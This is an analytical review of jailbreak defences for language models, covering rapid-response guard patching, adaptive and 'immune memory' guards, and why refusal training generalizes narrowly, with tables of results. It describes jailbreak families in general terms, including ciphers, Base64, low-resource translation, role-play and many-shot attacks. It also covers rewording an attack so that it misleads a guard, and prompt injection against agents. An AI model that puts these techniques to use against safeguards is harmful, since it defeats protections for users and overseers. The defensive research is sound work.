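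The few-shot guard used the attacks without changing the classifier's weights. It stored them in a memory bank, looked up the five most similar to each new input, and gave those to the classifier as examples.

In the last defence, a language model wrote a short reminder for each known attack, stating the principles the main model should follow. Peng and colleagues call this reminder a defence prompt. The language model revised it until the main model refused the attack but still answered a harmless request. When a new input resembled a stored attack, software didn't block it but added the matching defence prompt to the end of the user's message.

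The researchers tested all five defences on three main models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Mistral 7B. The same guard protected each model. The attacks came from six families, and they kept an altered version of each family out of the defences' training.

| Attack family | How it works, in general terms | What the altered version changed |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds | Added translated words, misspellings and stray characters |
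| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside another task, such as completing some code | Used a different kind of task |
| Skeleton Key | The prompt asks the model to attach a warning instead of refusing | Added another instruction that competes with refusal |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of a model complying | Used more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation moves towards the request over several turns | Encoded the user's messages |
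| Cipher | The request is in code | Used another code |

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public test collection. Peng and colleagues used one random set of 100 for the attacks that the defences could learn from, a second set to test the same form of attack, and a third to test the altered version. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defence couldn't do well by memorising requests. It had to recognise the form of attack when used with new requests, even after that form had been altered.

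### Results with one example per family

An attack counted as a success if the input got through the defence and another language model judged the answer harmful. With just one observed attack from each family, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate by 99.6% for the forms it had seen and by 93.6% for altered versions, averaged over the three models. This means that for every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded without the patch, about 4 of the seen form still did, compared with about 64 of the altered versions, or 16 times as many.

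Even so, 93.6% is a lot of cross-protection by the standards of influenza, where Canada's vaccine managed about 37% against subclade K.

Regular expressions also worked well against the seen forms, cutting the attack success rate more than fifteenfold with one example per family. But they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. The few-shot guard lost less, and the defence prompt was sometimes more effective against the altered versions than against the originals. Guard fine-tuning had the lowest attack success rates in both tests.

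Peng and colleagues didn't test why, but the way the defences work suggests some reasons. A regular expression matches particular characters, so it can miss a request when an attacker misspells a word or switches to another code, much as a mutation can remove the one site that an antibody binds. An embedding depends less on exact characters, but the embedding model was small and may have given quite different numbers to the same request in two different codes. Llama Guard 2 had already learned a great deal about language and harm before it was fine-tuned on jailbreaks. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught it to recognise disguised versions of requests it could already identify, and that ability should carry over to new wording better than a list of strings would.

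Most defences improved with more observed attacks to learn from. All five also refused more harmless WildChat requests than the original system did, though guard fine-tuning raised the rate only slightly. That increase was probably small partly because the guard trained on harmless WildChat messages and the researchers then measured false refusals on other WildChat messages. They point out that the original Llama Guard 2 had most likely never trained on WildChat, which gave the fine-tuned guard an advantage.

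Another reason to be careful with the figure is that ordinary messages are a poor test of whether a guard now blocks harmless requests that look like attacks. Many people role-play with chatbots for fun, and a guard that has just been trained on thousands of role-play jailbreaks might start blocking those conversations.

### What the extra attacks add

To measure the value of proliferation, Peng and colleagues used one observed attack per family and varied the number of generated attacks from zero to 1,000. When there were fewer than 1,000, they repeated the attacks they had to keep the amount of training constant, so that only the variety changed.

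Fine-tuning the guard on repeated copies of the seen attacks, with no generated ones, left an average attack success rate of 12% across the seen and altered forms. Using the full 1,000 generated attacks per family instead cut that rate by roughly 90%, to about 1.3%.

The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of the original success rate. If seen and altered attacks succeeded equally often before the patch, and 0.4% and 6.4% of those successes respectively remained afterwards, then the 1.3% average is 3.4% of the original rate, which was therefore about 38%. On this estimate, a guard trained on repeated copies of single attacks already stopped about two thirds of the successes, and proliferation stopped most of the rest.

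The other defences gained less. With the full set of generated attacks, jailbreaks succeeded about half as often against regular expressions and the embedding classifier. The defence prompt did better than guard fine-tuning or regular expressions when there were no generated attacks, but hardly improved when there were. A developer who couldn't generate good copies of the known attacks might therefore choose a different defence from one who could.

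Using a stronger model to generate new attacks helped less than generating more of them. Peng and colleagues compared language models of 8 billion to 405 billion parameters for this task. With guard fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 40% lower when they used the strongest model than when they used the weakest, but it didn't fall steadily in between. They suggest that other factors matter too, such as how varied the model's attacks are and how often it refuses to write them, since most such models have been trained to refuse harmful requests. For the other defences, the choice of model made little difference.

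### How much weight the 93.6% can bear

The patch changed only the guard, so an attack that gets past it reaches the same model as before. The 93.6% figure therefore doesn't show what would happen if the developer trained the main model on the same examples. The guard also read only inputs, so it couldn't catch a harmful request by checking the model's answer.

The altered versions are a bigger worry. Peng and colleagues wrote one for each family, and some differ from the original more than others. Adding more examples to a many-shot attack changes its form little, while switching from one code to another changes nearly every character. The families also overlap. The altered version of PAIR used translation, misspellings and stray characters, all of which the ordinary version of ReNeLLM already used. Because the guard trained on all six families together, its training data already included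 those tricks, and the cipher family had supplied encoded requests like those in the altered version of Crescendo. An attacker who used an alteration found in none of the six families might succeed more often than the average suggests.

Above all, the researchers fixed the altered attacks in advance, and nobody searched for attacks that the new guard would miss. Subclade K was a harder kind of test in this respect because it arose through antigenic drift. An attacker who can send messages to a patched system can likewise keep the changes that work. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know about rapid response may be able to design attacks around its weaknesses, and they leave this to further research. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) warns that reported robustness can quickly go out of date as attackers retune old attacks or combine them into stronger ones.

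The researchers' preparation for the paper gives a hint of how this might go. The published many-shot attack never got past the guard, so they added wording that misled the guard about whether the message was safe, and the attack then worked. They did this before the patch, but it took one simple change.

Repeated attempts also matter, as they do for any patch that an attack still has some chance of getting past. The guard will usually block near copies of a message it has already blocked, so sending them gains the attacker little, but an attacker who learns from each refusal could gain a lot.

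The 99.6% is also less precise than it looks. If each family produced one attack per request, three models, six families and 100 requests make 1,800 test attacks. Peng and colleagues left out the many-shot attack on GPT-4o because it never worked, which leaves 1,700. Even if all of those had succeeded without the patch, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about seven successes, so a few more or fewer would change the figure noticeably. The 93.6% is based on more attacks that still worked after the patch, so its main uncertainty is how well six hand-picked alterations represent what attackers would try.

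### Noticing a new attack

Rapid response needs someone to notice the first attack, but Peng and colleagues supplied that attack to their system directly. In practice, the benefit also depends on how soon the developer notices the attack and how much harm can happen in the meantime. Some later systems try to detect attacks automatically.

Yang and colleagues' guard, AdaptiveGuard, measures how far each input lies from the ordinary safe and unsafe requests in its training data. It flags inputs beyond a set distance as possible new attacks and trains on them one at a time. In a test with ten kinds of attack, it flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks. The researchers then updated the guard on flagged attacks of one kind and tested it on 50 others of the same kind. It reached its best performance after a median of two updates. The guard needed two updates for template attacks and 38 for the slowest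 kind. Encoded requests and requests translated into Zulu were among the harder kinds.

This is very fast, but the test was easier than Peng and colleagues' altered versions. All the attacks of one kind disguised different requests with the same method, so a guard could learn the method's obvious marks from a couple of examples. The researchers checked for false refusals using ordinary natural-language requests, but not harmless messages in Zulu, which the guard might have started to block.

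Piet and colleagues found that a detector could keep up with gradual change largely by itself. Each week it labelled the new messages as jailbreaks or harmless requests, and they retrained it as if all its labels were correct. They supplied human labels only for the first month. When set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for a detector they did not retrain. Retraining with human labels every week did no better.

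The method works only if the detector already catches most of each week's new attacks. It would miss a completely new kind, which would then go into the training data labelled as harmless. To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that tests what an attack does rather than what it looks like. It takes any message that has drawn a harmful answer and replaces the harmful request with ten others, each asking for a different type of harm. If the model gives at least five types of harmful answer, the rest of the message must be a jailbreak that works with almost any harmful request.

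With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, this second system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. But it found some machine-written attacks that the detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts to new threats, so that the analysts could supply the first examples for a patch. For both systems, they assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it.

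### Rapid response in production

*Rapid Poison* reports that Anthropic uses rapid response among its stricter safeguards, and finds that attackers can corrupt the training data that rapid response generates. The fullest public account of such a system in daily use comes from the Chinese security company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated its commercial guard since April 2026.

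The method is close to Peng and colleagues', though it starts with at least 30 examples instead of one. Staff confirm that an attack is new and describe how it works. Language models turn the description and examples into rewriting rules, then apply the rules to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. This produces about 4,000 training examples per round. Half of them are harmless requests in the same disguise, which Peng and colleagues didn't include. Other checks remove badly labelled examples and concentrate the training on cases the current guard gets wrong. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's old manual process.

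The harmless half turned out to be important. Before its round of training on role-play jailbreaks, the guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests, but only because it blocked most role-play, including 66.9% of the harmless requests. After training, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. Almost all of the improvement was in how it handled harmless requests, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

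Ming and colleagues tested three jailbreak techniques on customer traffic and on attacks they reproduced from published papers. They report F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the guard misses harmful inputs or blocks harmless ones. Each technique had its own round of training, with several rounds on other threats in between.

| Technique | Test attacks | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after |
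|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | Customer traffic | 73 | 73 | 97 |
| Classical Chinese | Published attack | 75 | 75 | 94 |
| Role-play | Customer traffic | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Role-play | Published attack | 82 | 89 | 98 |
| Mathematical notation | Customer traffic | 58 | 69 | 97 |
| Mathematical notation | Published attack | 71 | 77 | 92 |

The gains carried over well from one version of a technique to another. The system had not trained on the published attacks, but its scores on them rose nearly as high as those on customer traffic. The published attacks are probably better evidence than Peng and colleagues' altered versions, because other researchers invented them. They may not be fully independent, though, because Sangfor's staff look for new techniques in recent papers, among other places, and could have drawn on a published attack when they described a technique.

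Much less carried over from one technique to another. Five rounds on other threats raised the score for mathematical notation on customer traffic by 11 points, and a round on mathematical notation itself then added 28. In Peng and colleagues' test, the guard had at least one example from each of the six families it faced, so the 93.6% doesn't measure how well it would do against a new family.

Other adaptive guards report high overall detection rates. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a guard against an attacking system that also keeps changing, and reports that the guard catches an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares inputs with stored knowledge about prompts and harmful material, and detected 93.1% of attacks at the input stage in a test with more than ten jailbreak methods. These figures are useful for choosing a guard, but they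 can't be compared with the 99.6% and the 93.6% because they don't separate attacks the guard had learned from, altered versions of those attacks and new ones.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The language models that generate the examples are weak in such languages, and the system failed twice before passing the problem to staff.

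## Defences built on the model of immune memory

Sangfor's guard takes most of a day to learn a new attack, and somebody has to confirm the attack first. Some researchers want defences that learn during use, within minutes and without staff. Several say they copied immune memory, and they call parts of their software "antibodies" or "immune detection". Their designs differ mostly in whether they store the memory in the model's weights, in a bank of the model's internal states, or in a list of rules written in English.

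### Memory in the weights

In *Test-Time Immunization*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that it is easier to recognise a harmful answer than to avoid giving one. Their system therefore lets the main model answer, checks the answer and, if it is harmful, retrains the model to refuse that input.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Yu and colleagues add an artificial token, called a gist token, after the end of the answer. They train it so that its hidden state reflects whether the answer is harmful, and a small classifier uses that hidden state to label the answer as harmful or not. The model has already processed the rest of the conversation by then, so the extra token adds very little computation. In a timing test, the check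 raised the average time per request from 7.18 to 7.21 seconds, compared with 36.13 seconds when a language model reviewed each answer.

The detector's training data paired harmful and harmless requests with harmful and harmless answers. A harmful request that got a refusal was labelled safe, and a harmless request that got a harmful answer was labelled a jailbreak, so the detector had to classify each exchange by the answer rather than the request. None of the requests were disguised, so the detector was tested without having been trained on any jailbreak prompts.

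When the detector flags an answer, the system stores the input together with a refusal. It then trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights in the model's last 15 layers, on the stored pairs and some ordinary questions and answers. It also trains the detector further, using the harmful answer as an example of a jailbreak and the refusal as an example of a safe reply. In the published algorithm, the user still receives the flagged answer, so the first few attackers get harmful answers.

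The detector reads its hidden state from a layer in the middle of the model, before the layers that contain the adapter. If it read the last layer instead, each round of training would change the numbers it relies on. It might then start to flag harmless answers, and the system would train the model to refuse harmless requests. Yu and colleagues tested a version that read the last layer and had no gist token. With Llama 3 8B, it refused 19.7% of harmless requests, compared with 0.2% for the full system. (That version differed in two ways, so the missing gist token may account for some of the gap.)

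### How much the retrained model learned

The main tests used streams of requests, half harmless and half attacks from a single family. Two of the three families target models that can read images. FigStep puts the harmful request into a picture of text and asks the model to fill in the blanks, and MM-SafetyBench does something similar with more elaborate pictures. The third, I-FSJ, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. Without a defence, 94% to 100% of these attacks succeeded. With Test-Time Immunization, 0.6% to 4.8% succeeded over a whole stream, and none succeeded in the second half of any stream.

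The models learned quickly, needing fewer than ten examples for FigStep. With I-FSJ on Llama 3 8B, about five of 520 attacks succeeded. The detector caught only 40% of these, which would be two, but two examples were apparently enough for the model to learn from. The detector did badly because I-FSJ prompts are about 3,000 tokens long, and it had trained on conversations of under 300.

But these attacks were also easy to learn. FigStep sends the same standard text with every picture, so a model can stop it by refusing whenever that text appears. Yu and colleagues also counted refusals generously. They had trained the model on stock refusals, and they treated any answer that began with a listed phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an", as a refusal. An answer that apologised and then helped would have counted as a refusal. A fourth attack, GCG, adds a computer-generated string of characters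 to the request, and its success rate fell only from 21.5% to 7.7%.

False refusals were rare in these tests, at 2.7% or less, but the harmless requests were ordinary ones, such as questions about photographs. The tests don't show how the model would respond to a harmless request much closer to FigStep, such as a photograph of a half-completed form sent with a request for help filling in the blanks.

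Yu and colleagues also checked whether the protection lasts. Training a neural network on something new often erases what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They sent a model FigStep attacks, then MM-SafetyBench attacks, then FigStep again. The attacks succeeded 1.4%, 6.6% and 0.0% of the time, and they concluded that the model had not forgotten.

Another experiment in the paper weakens this conclusion. It trained a model on one of the two families, froze it, and tested it on the other. Training on FigStep reduced the success rate of MM-SafetyBench from 99.8% to 84.3%, an effectiveness of about 16%. Training on MM-SafetyBench reduced the success rate of FigStep from 100% to 0%. In the sequence of three, the MM-SafetyBench attacks alone could therefore have protected the model against the second round of FigStep, even if it had forgotten the first. Sending MM-SafetyBench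 first and last, with FigStep in between, would have been a better test.

The uneven transfer is probably the most useful result in the paper. Yu and colleagues attribute it to complexity, because a model that learns from the more complex attack can handle the simpler one, but not the other way round. If that is generally true, developers should train on the most complex examples they can find, but the evidence so far is limited to one pair of attack families and one model. In the direction that worked badly, the protection was well below what Canada's influenza vaccine gave against subclade K. Training on FigStep first didn't seem to speed up later learning either. The 6.6% for MM-SafetyBench in the sequence is higher than the 1.0% and 4.8% for models with no earlier training.

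### Memory in a bank of internal states

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, leave the model's weights alone. They built a guard with a memory bank in two halves, one for hidden states from past attacks and one for hidden states from harmless requests. When a new input arrives, a language model processes it, and the guard takes the hidden state of the last token. It then looks up the most similar entries in the bank, using a measure called cosine similarity:

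cosine similarity = (x · y) ÷ (|x| × |y|)

Here x and y are two hidden states, treated as arrows in a space with thousands of dimensions. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The guard averages the closest attack entries and the closest harmless entries separately, then compares the new hidden state with each average. If the attack average is more similar, the guard labels the input a jailbreak.

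This rule sets no minimum similarity and no minimum gap between the two similarities. An input with a similarity of 0.82 to the attacks and 0.81 to the harmless requests counts as a jailbreak. An input unlike anything in the bank still gets one label or the other, although it should be treated as uncertain. The choice of layer also matters, because a model's layers capture different aspects of a text. Leng and colleagues use the layer at which attacks and harmless requests are least similar on average.

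A second stage checks the label. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drafts a response to the input, and another reviews the draft along with the input and the label from the first stage. If the draft is unsafe or needlessly cautious, the reviewer sends it back with comments until it passes. Leng and colleagues compare the first copy to dendritic cells, which swallow pathogens and pick out their characteristic features, and the second to helper T cells. The draft stays inside the guard, so the system can learn from an attack without anyone receiving a harmful answer, whereas Yu and colleagues' system can learn only after someone has received one.

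Finally, the guard stores the hidden state in the half of the bank that matches the verdict. New entries first go into a short-term store that the guard doesn't search. Only new kinds of attack and high-quality examples move to the permanent bank. This selection should keep out some of the mistakes.

Such a bank can hold unsafe concepts instead of attacks. *JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses a bank of this kind to protect models that read images, and updates it during use.

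### What the memory bank adds

Leng and colleagues tested their guard on five open models with 850 attacks from each of six families. The detection rate averages 83% over the 30 combinations of model and family, but they give 85% in their introduction and 98% in their abstract. A revised version, *From static to adaptive* (Leng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports 94%.

The 94% is probably not an average over the five models, since it matches the first version's overall score for Mistral 7B, the model with the best results. The accuracy listed for the revised version on each family also matches the best single-model result for that family in the earlier table. For requests translated into Zulu, for example, the listed figure is 92%. In the earlier table, the guard reached 92% on Mistral 7B but detected only 19% of the Zulu requests on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. Meta's ordinary Llama Guard did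 better on both, with 55% and 35%.

None of these percentages says anything about false alarms. The main table gives accuracy and F1, which is calculated from precision (the share of blocked inputs that were really attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that the guard blocked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The tests seem to have contained no harmless requests, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. If a test contains only attacks, every blocked input is an attack, so precision is 1, accuracy equals recall, and F1 is 2 × accuracy ÷ (1 + accuracy). The guard's results in the table all fit this formula. For example, an accuracy of 0.19 gives the listed F1 of 0.32. Leng and colleagues ran separate tests on three collections that do include harmless requests. They report that the guard rarely blocked those requests, and that it was about 85% accurate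 on one collection of real-world jailbreaks it had not encountered before.

They also switched off parts of the guard to measure what each contributes. The results below show the share of attacks the guard detected for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4o mini in the second stage.

| Attack family | Full guard | Without the memory stage | Memory stage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 96% | 95% |
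| PAIR | 76% | 57% | 72% |
| DrAttack | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| Base64 encoding | 60% | 88% | 0% |
| Zulu | 19% | 16% | 3% |
| Average | 70% | 71% | 50% |

On this model, the guard did about as well without the memory as with it, although Leng and colleagues conclude that both stages are indispensable. The memory helped a good deal against PAIR but made the guard worse against DrAttack and Base64. One possible reason for the Base64 result is that a small model like Llama 2 7B can't decode Base64 very well, so its hidden state contains little sign of the harmful request. The memory stage then labels the input harmless and passes that label to the reviewer, which may repeat the mistake. Using a better reviewer helped more than adding the memory, since replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4 raises the average to 78% with no memory stage.

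The best evidence that the memory works comes from a test in which Leng and colleagues attacked the guard for up to ten rounds. Detection improved over the rounds when the guard could update its memory bank and stayed flat when it couldn't. So the bank helps with attacks like those it holds. The main table doesn't show how much it helps, because it doesn't separate attacks that resembled stored entries from new ones.

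### Memory in written rules

Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, don't mention immunity, but their system works in a similar way. It starts with an empty memory and learns only from attacks that succeed. It stores rules in plain English, each with a label for a type of disguise, a description of it and an instruction to refuse. One of their examples, labelled "roleplay-nested-persona", is a rule to refuse to give detailed instructions when a request uses layers of role-play. The rule leaves out what the attacker wanted, so it should also apply when someone uses the same disguise to ask for something else.

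For each new input, a language model checks whether the input uses a disguise and, if so, whether the disguise matches a label in the memory. The system retrieves at most two matching rules. It then chooses between a firm refusal, a softer one and a normal answer, and the main model writes its reply accordingly. A judge then scores the reply for harmfulness from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more, the system writes a new rule or updates an old one. It discards duplicates and keeps no more than four rules per label.

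Selecting the relevant rules and enforcing them both matter. When Hu and Hooi added every rule to every prompt, the model often failed to refuse. It also complied with many attacks when they added the relevant rules as reminders, without the step that orders a refusal.

The tests used harmful requests from AdvBench, disguised in four ways, on two small open models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On Gemini, the attacks' success rate fell to nearly zero after the first batch of 20, for every disguise. The success rates below cover the whole stream for one of the small models, Qwen2.5 7B, as scored by a separate judge. AegisLLM, another defence that uses several language models together, keeps nothing from one request to the next.

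| Attack family | How it works, in general terms | No defence | AegisLLM | Rule memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Stories inside stories | 14.6% | 1% | 3.5% |
| CodeChameleon | The request is encrypted, with code to decrypt it | 57.0% | 4% | 1.4% |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside another task | 27.0% | 2% | 1.1% |
| FlipAttack | The text is reversed | 30.4% | 1% | 0.4% |

The rules clearly worked, but AegisLLM, a defence with no memory, did almost as well, and it did better against DeepInception. Hu and Hooi call AegisLLM a strong peer and argue that it lacks the benefits of accumulated experience, but on these attacks those benefits were at most a few percentage points.

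The small models also learned more slowly than Gemini. DeepInception succeeded against Qwen on 3.5% of the 520 AdvBench requests, or about 18 times. It would have succeeded only about three times if Qwen had stopped giving harmful answers after the first 20 attacks.

Part of the problem may be that the system has no outside judge during use, so the model scores its own replies. If the model doesn't recognise a reply as harmful, the system writes no rule. The system also never writes a rule for an input it classified as undisguised. An attack subtle enough to pass for an ordinary request could therefore succeed repeatedly without the system ever adding a rule against it.

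Hu and Hooi's own test suggests that false refusals increase as the memory grows, although they write in their abstract that this does not happen. The test used XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer. Qwen refused 3.6% of these requests when the memory was empty and 9.6% after the system had learned rules for all four kinds of disguise. Hu and Hooi attribute the false refusals to the classifier, which mistook some of the requests for attacks, and not to the rules. But a classifier mistake does no harm unless there is a rule for it to trigger. Each new rule therefore adds another way for a harmless request to be wrongly refused, and the system has no procedure for retiring old rules or settling conflicts between them.

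On ordinary tests of knowledge and arithmetic, the defended models scored within about two and a half points of the undefended ones. Replies took 1.43 times as long.

### Comparing the three kinds of memory

All three can learn much faster than Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours per round. Retraining the weights is the slowest. In Yu and colleagues' timing test, training took an average of 0.67 seconds per request over 1,040 requests, or about 700 seconds. About 14 attacks succeeded in the matching experiment, so each update probably took a little under a minute. The model had 7 billion weights, and Yu and colleagues tried nothing larger than 13 billion. Adding a memory bank entry or a rule needs no training, only a few calls to a language model, but both methods add work to every request. Leng and colleagues put the delay from their guard at about 10 seconds per query, which most chatbot users would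 notice. Yu and colleagues' system shortened the average reply because refusals are short, but half of the requests in that test were attacks. With ordinary traffic, this saving would mostly disappear.

It is harder to say which kind protects best against variants, since none of the three teams ran a test with altered versions like Peng and colleagues' test. Yu and colleagues mixed two families in one test, but they didn't alter either family's disguise after the model had learned it. In their main tests, Hu and Hooi presented each family separately and also kept its disguise the same. In their printed example of a rule working on a later attack, the two prompts differ only in the harmful request in the middle. They also say their defence withstood an attack that combined several disguises to slip past the rules, but they give no success rate for it.

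A rule written in English should in principle cover the most variants of an attack. Someone who renames the characters in a story or adds another layer to it has changed nearly every word, but "layers of role-play" still describes the result. A hidden state depends on how the particular model processes the text, and the Zulu results show that this can fail badly when the model is poor at the language. For weights, the only evidence is the transfer between FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which was complete in one direction and slight in the other. The training did not specify which features of an attack the model should learn. It could learn the strategy or just the standard text, and from FigStep it seems to have learned mostly the text.

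Mistakes are easiest to correct in written rules. If customers complain that a chatbot won't help with their novels, a developer can read the list, find the rule about role-play and rewrite it. An entry in a memory bank is just as easy to delete but harder to find, because it is a list of thousands of numbers that a person can't interpret. The developer would have to look up which entries the blocked requests had matched. A developer can't remove a single lesson from an adapter's weights, but can remove the whole adapter, which undoes everything it has learned, or delete the bad example from the stored pairs and train a new adapter on the rest.

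A defence may also need rebuilding when the developer replaces the main model, which happens every few months. An adapter made for one model won't fit the next. Hidden states don't carry over either, so the developer would have to run all the original attacks through the new model to rebuild the bank. Rules in English can stay as they are, although a new model may not need all of them.

*AgentAntibody* (2026) describes a system designed so that users can correct it. It protects AI agents (models that carry out tasks such as handling email) against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Users can mark any action as a successful attack or a false alarm, and the system records which of its memory entries, called antibodies, affected that action, if any did. If an attack succeeded and no antibody matched it, the system creates one. If an antibody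 matched but failed to stop the attack, the system strengthens the response. After a false alarm, it narrows what the antibody matches. Each change is the smallest that the evidence supports.

When nothing matches and nobody complains, *AgentAntibody* leaves its memory unchanged. This is sensible, because the action may have been an attack that everyone missed. Leng and colleagues' guard is more vulnerable to missed attacks, because if its reviewer passes one as harmless, the hidden state can be stored in the harmless half of the bank and make the next attack of that kind look more harmless. However, *AgentAntibody* depends on users noticing what went wrong, and someone whose agent has quietly forwarded their email to a stranger may never find out.

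## The case that a patch covers only what it was shown

Yu and colleagues' model still complied with most MM-SafetyBench attacks after training on FigStep. Some researchers expect patches in general to have this limit. They think a model trained on refusals learns whatever the examples have in common, which may be a phrase, a format or a style instead of the harm. The patch then stops attacks that share this feature but does little against others.

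The forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* makes a strong version of this case. It argues that safety training gave models a rule that produces refusals on familiar kinds of input, but not the rule developers intended. It also argues that ignorance can't explain jailbreaks, because the models have read enough to recognise a request for a nerve agent recipe as harmful, and apparently do so even while answering it.

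### Abilities that spread further than refusals

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early account of how this could come about. A language model picks up many languages, codes, file formats and styles from its first round of training, but its later safety training covers far fewer of them. The model may then be able to follow instructions in a form that none of its refusal examples had. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. (They also describe a second cause of jailbreaks, competing objectives, in which an attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.)

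The clearest example in "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" is Base64, a standard code that writes data as letters and digits. The test used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming, some of them slightly adapted. When the requests were in plain text, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered one and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. When they were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 and Claude answered 12. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one in Base64, mostly because it couldn't read the code: 29 of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64 but had not learned to reliably refuse harmful requests written in it.

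The argument doesn't depend on these models, which are long out of date. Each new ability gives attackers another form for a request, and the model may answer unless safety training covers that form too. A guard classifier weaker than the model it protects has the same problem, since it can't flag a request it can't decode. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model, which they call safety-capability parity.

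Wei and colleagues also found an apparent effect of a patch. GPT-4 answered 75% of the requests under one popular role-play attack and 53% under another, while Claude v1.3 answered none under either. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. However, Claude also refused a harmless request when they put it inside these role-plays, and at least one of their other attacks worked for each of the 32 harmful requests. So Claude may have learned to refuse a certain kind of role-play regardless of what the user wanted. One harmless request is weak evidence for that, and outsiders can't see Claude's training data.

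### A phrase or an intention

A made-up case shows why a model might learn such a rule. Suppose a developer collects 100 jailbreaks copied from the same website. Each opens with the same sentence about a wizard's apprentice, followed by a different harmful request. The developer trains a guard on these and on 100 ordinary harmless messages.

The guard could learn to block any message that contains the wizard sentence, or any message that asks for something harmful. It could also learn to block a message that has either of these features, or only a message that has both. All four rules get all 200 training examples right. They differ only on messages that the developer didn't include:

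| Message | In the training data? | Block the sentence | Block the harm | Block either | Block only both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the sentence | Yes | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Harmless, without it | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harmless, with the sentence | No | Blocked (wrong) | Allowed | Blocked (wrong) | Allowed |
| Harmful, without it | No | Allowed (wrong) | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed (wrong) |

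Another 10,000 jailbreaks from the same website wouldn't help, because all four rules would get those right too. If the developer adds harmless stories about the wizard's apprentice, "block the sentence" and "block either" would wrongly block them. If the developer adds harmful requests without the sentence, "block the sentence" and "block only both" would wrongly allow them. The developer needs both kinds of example to rule out everything except "block the harm".

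A real guard can learn a mixture of the four rules. But training mainly corrects errors, so once a fixed sentence is enough to predict every label, there is little pressure on the guard to learn anything harder. A guard already trained on plain harmful requests, as Llama Guard 2 was before Peng and colleagues patched it, starts with the last row of the table partly covered. The third row is easier to forget. Sangfor fills it with harmless requests in the same disguise as the attacks. For prompt injection, there is the NotInject test set, which *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes as harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

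Real classifiers do learn rules like "block the sentence". Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, and it sorted new examples from the same two collections with over 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each harmful request with something innocent but keep the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the same requests, accuracy rose again, to between 83% and 100%. The probes had mostly learned how the harmful collection was worded.

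Certain words also triggered the probes, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless but alarming questions. A much cruder method, counting only words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, with accuracies of 84% to 100%. This suggests the collections differed so much in style that a classifier hardly needed to learn anything about harm.

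The same probes missed harmful requests from other collections, even though these were plainly worded and no attacker had disguised them. One probe, which read the hidden states of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but detected only 0.4% of the requests in AdvBench. However, the probes were trained on only one collection of harmful requests, which is about the narrowest training a classifier could have, and a commercial guard gets far more.

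### Repairing one rewording

A more direct test is to patch a model against one attack and see how far the patch generalizes. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that rewording harmful requests in the past tense defeated refusal training on many models. On GPT-4o, it raised the attack success rate from 1% to 88% with 20 attempts per request. They then tried to patch GPT-3.5 Turbo against the attack.

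Andriushchenko and Flammarion began with 100 harmful requests, picked 50 at random for training, and kept the other 50 for the test. They used a language model to produce 394 reworded versions of the training requests and paired each version with a short refusal. They kept the number of refusals at 394 and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in with them from about 900 to about 19,000. To measure false refusals, they used 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

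| Refusals as a share of the training data | Requests answered within 20 attempts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
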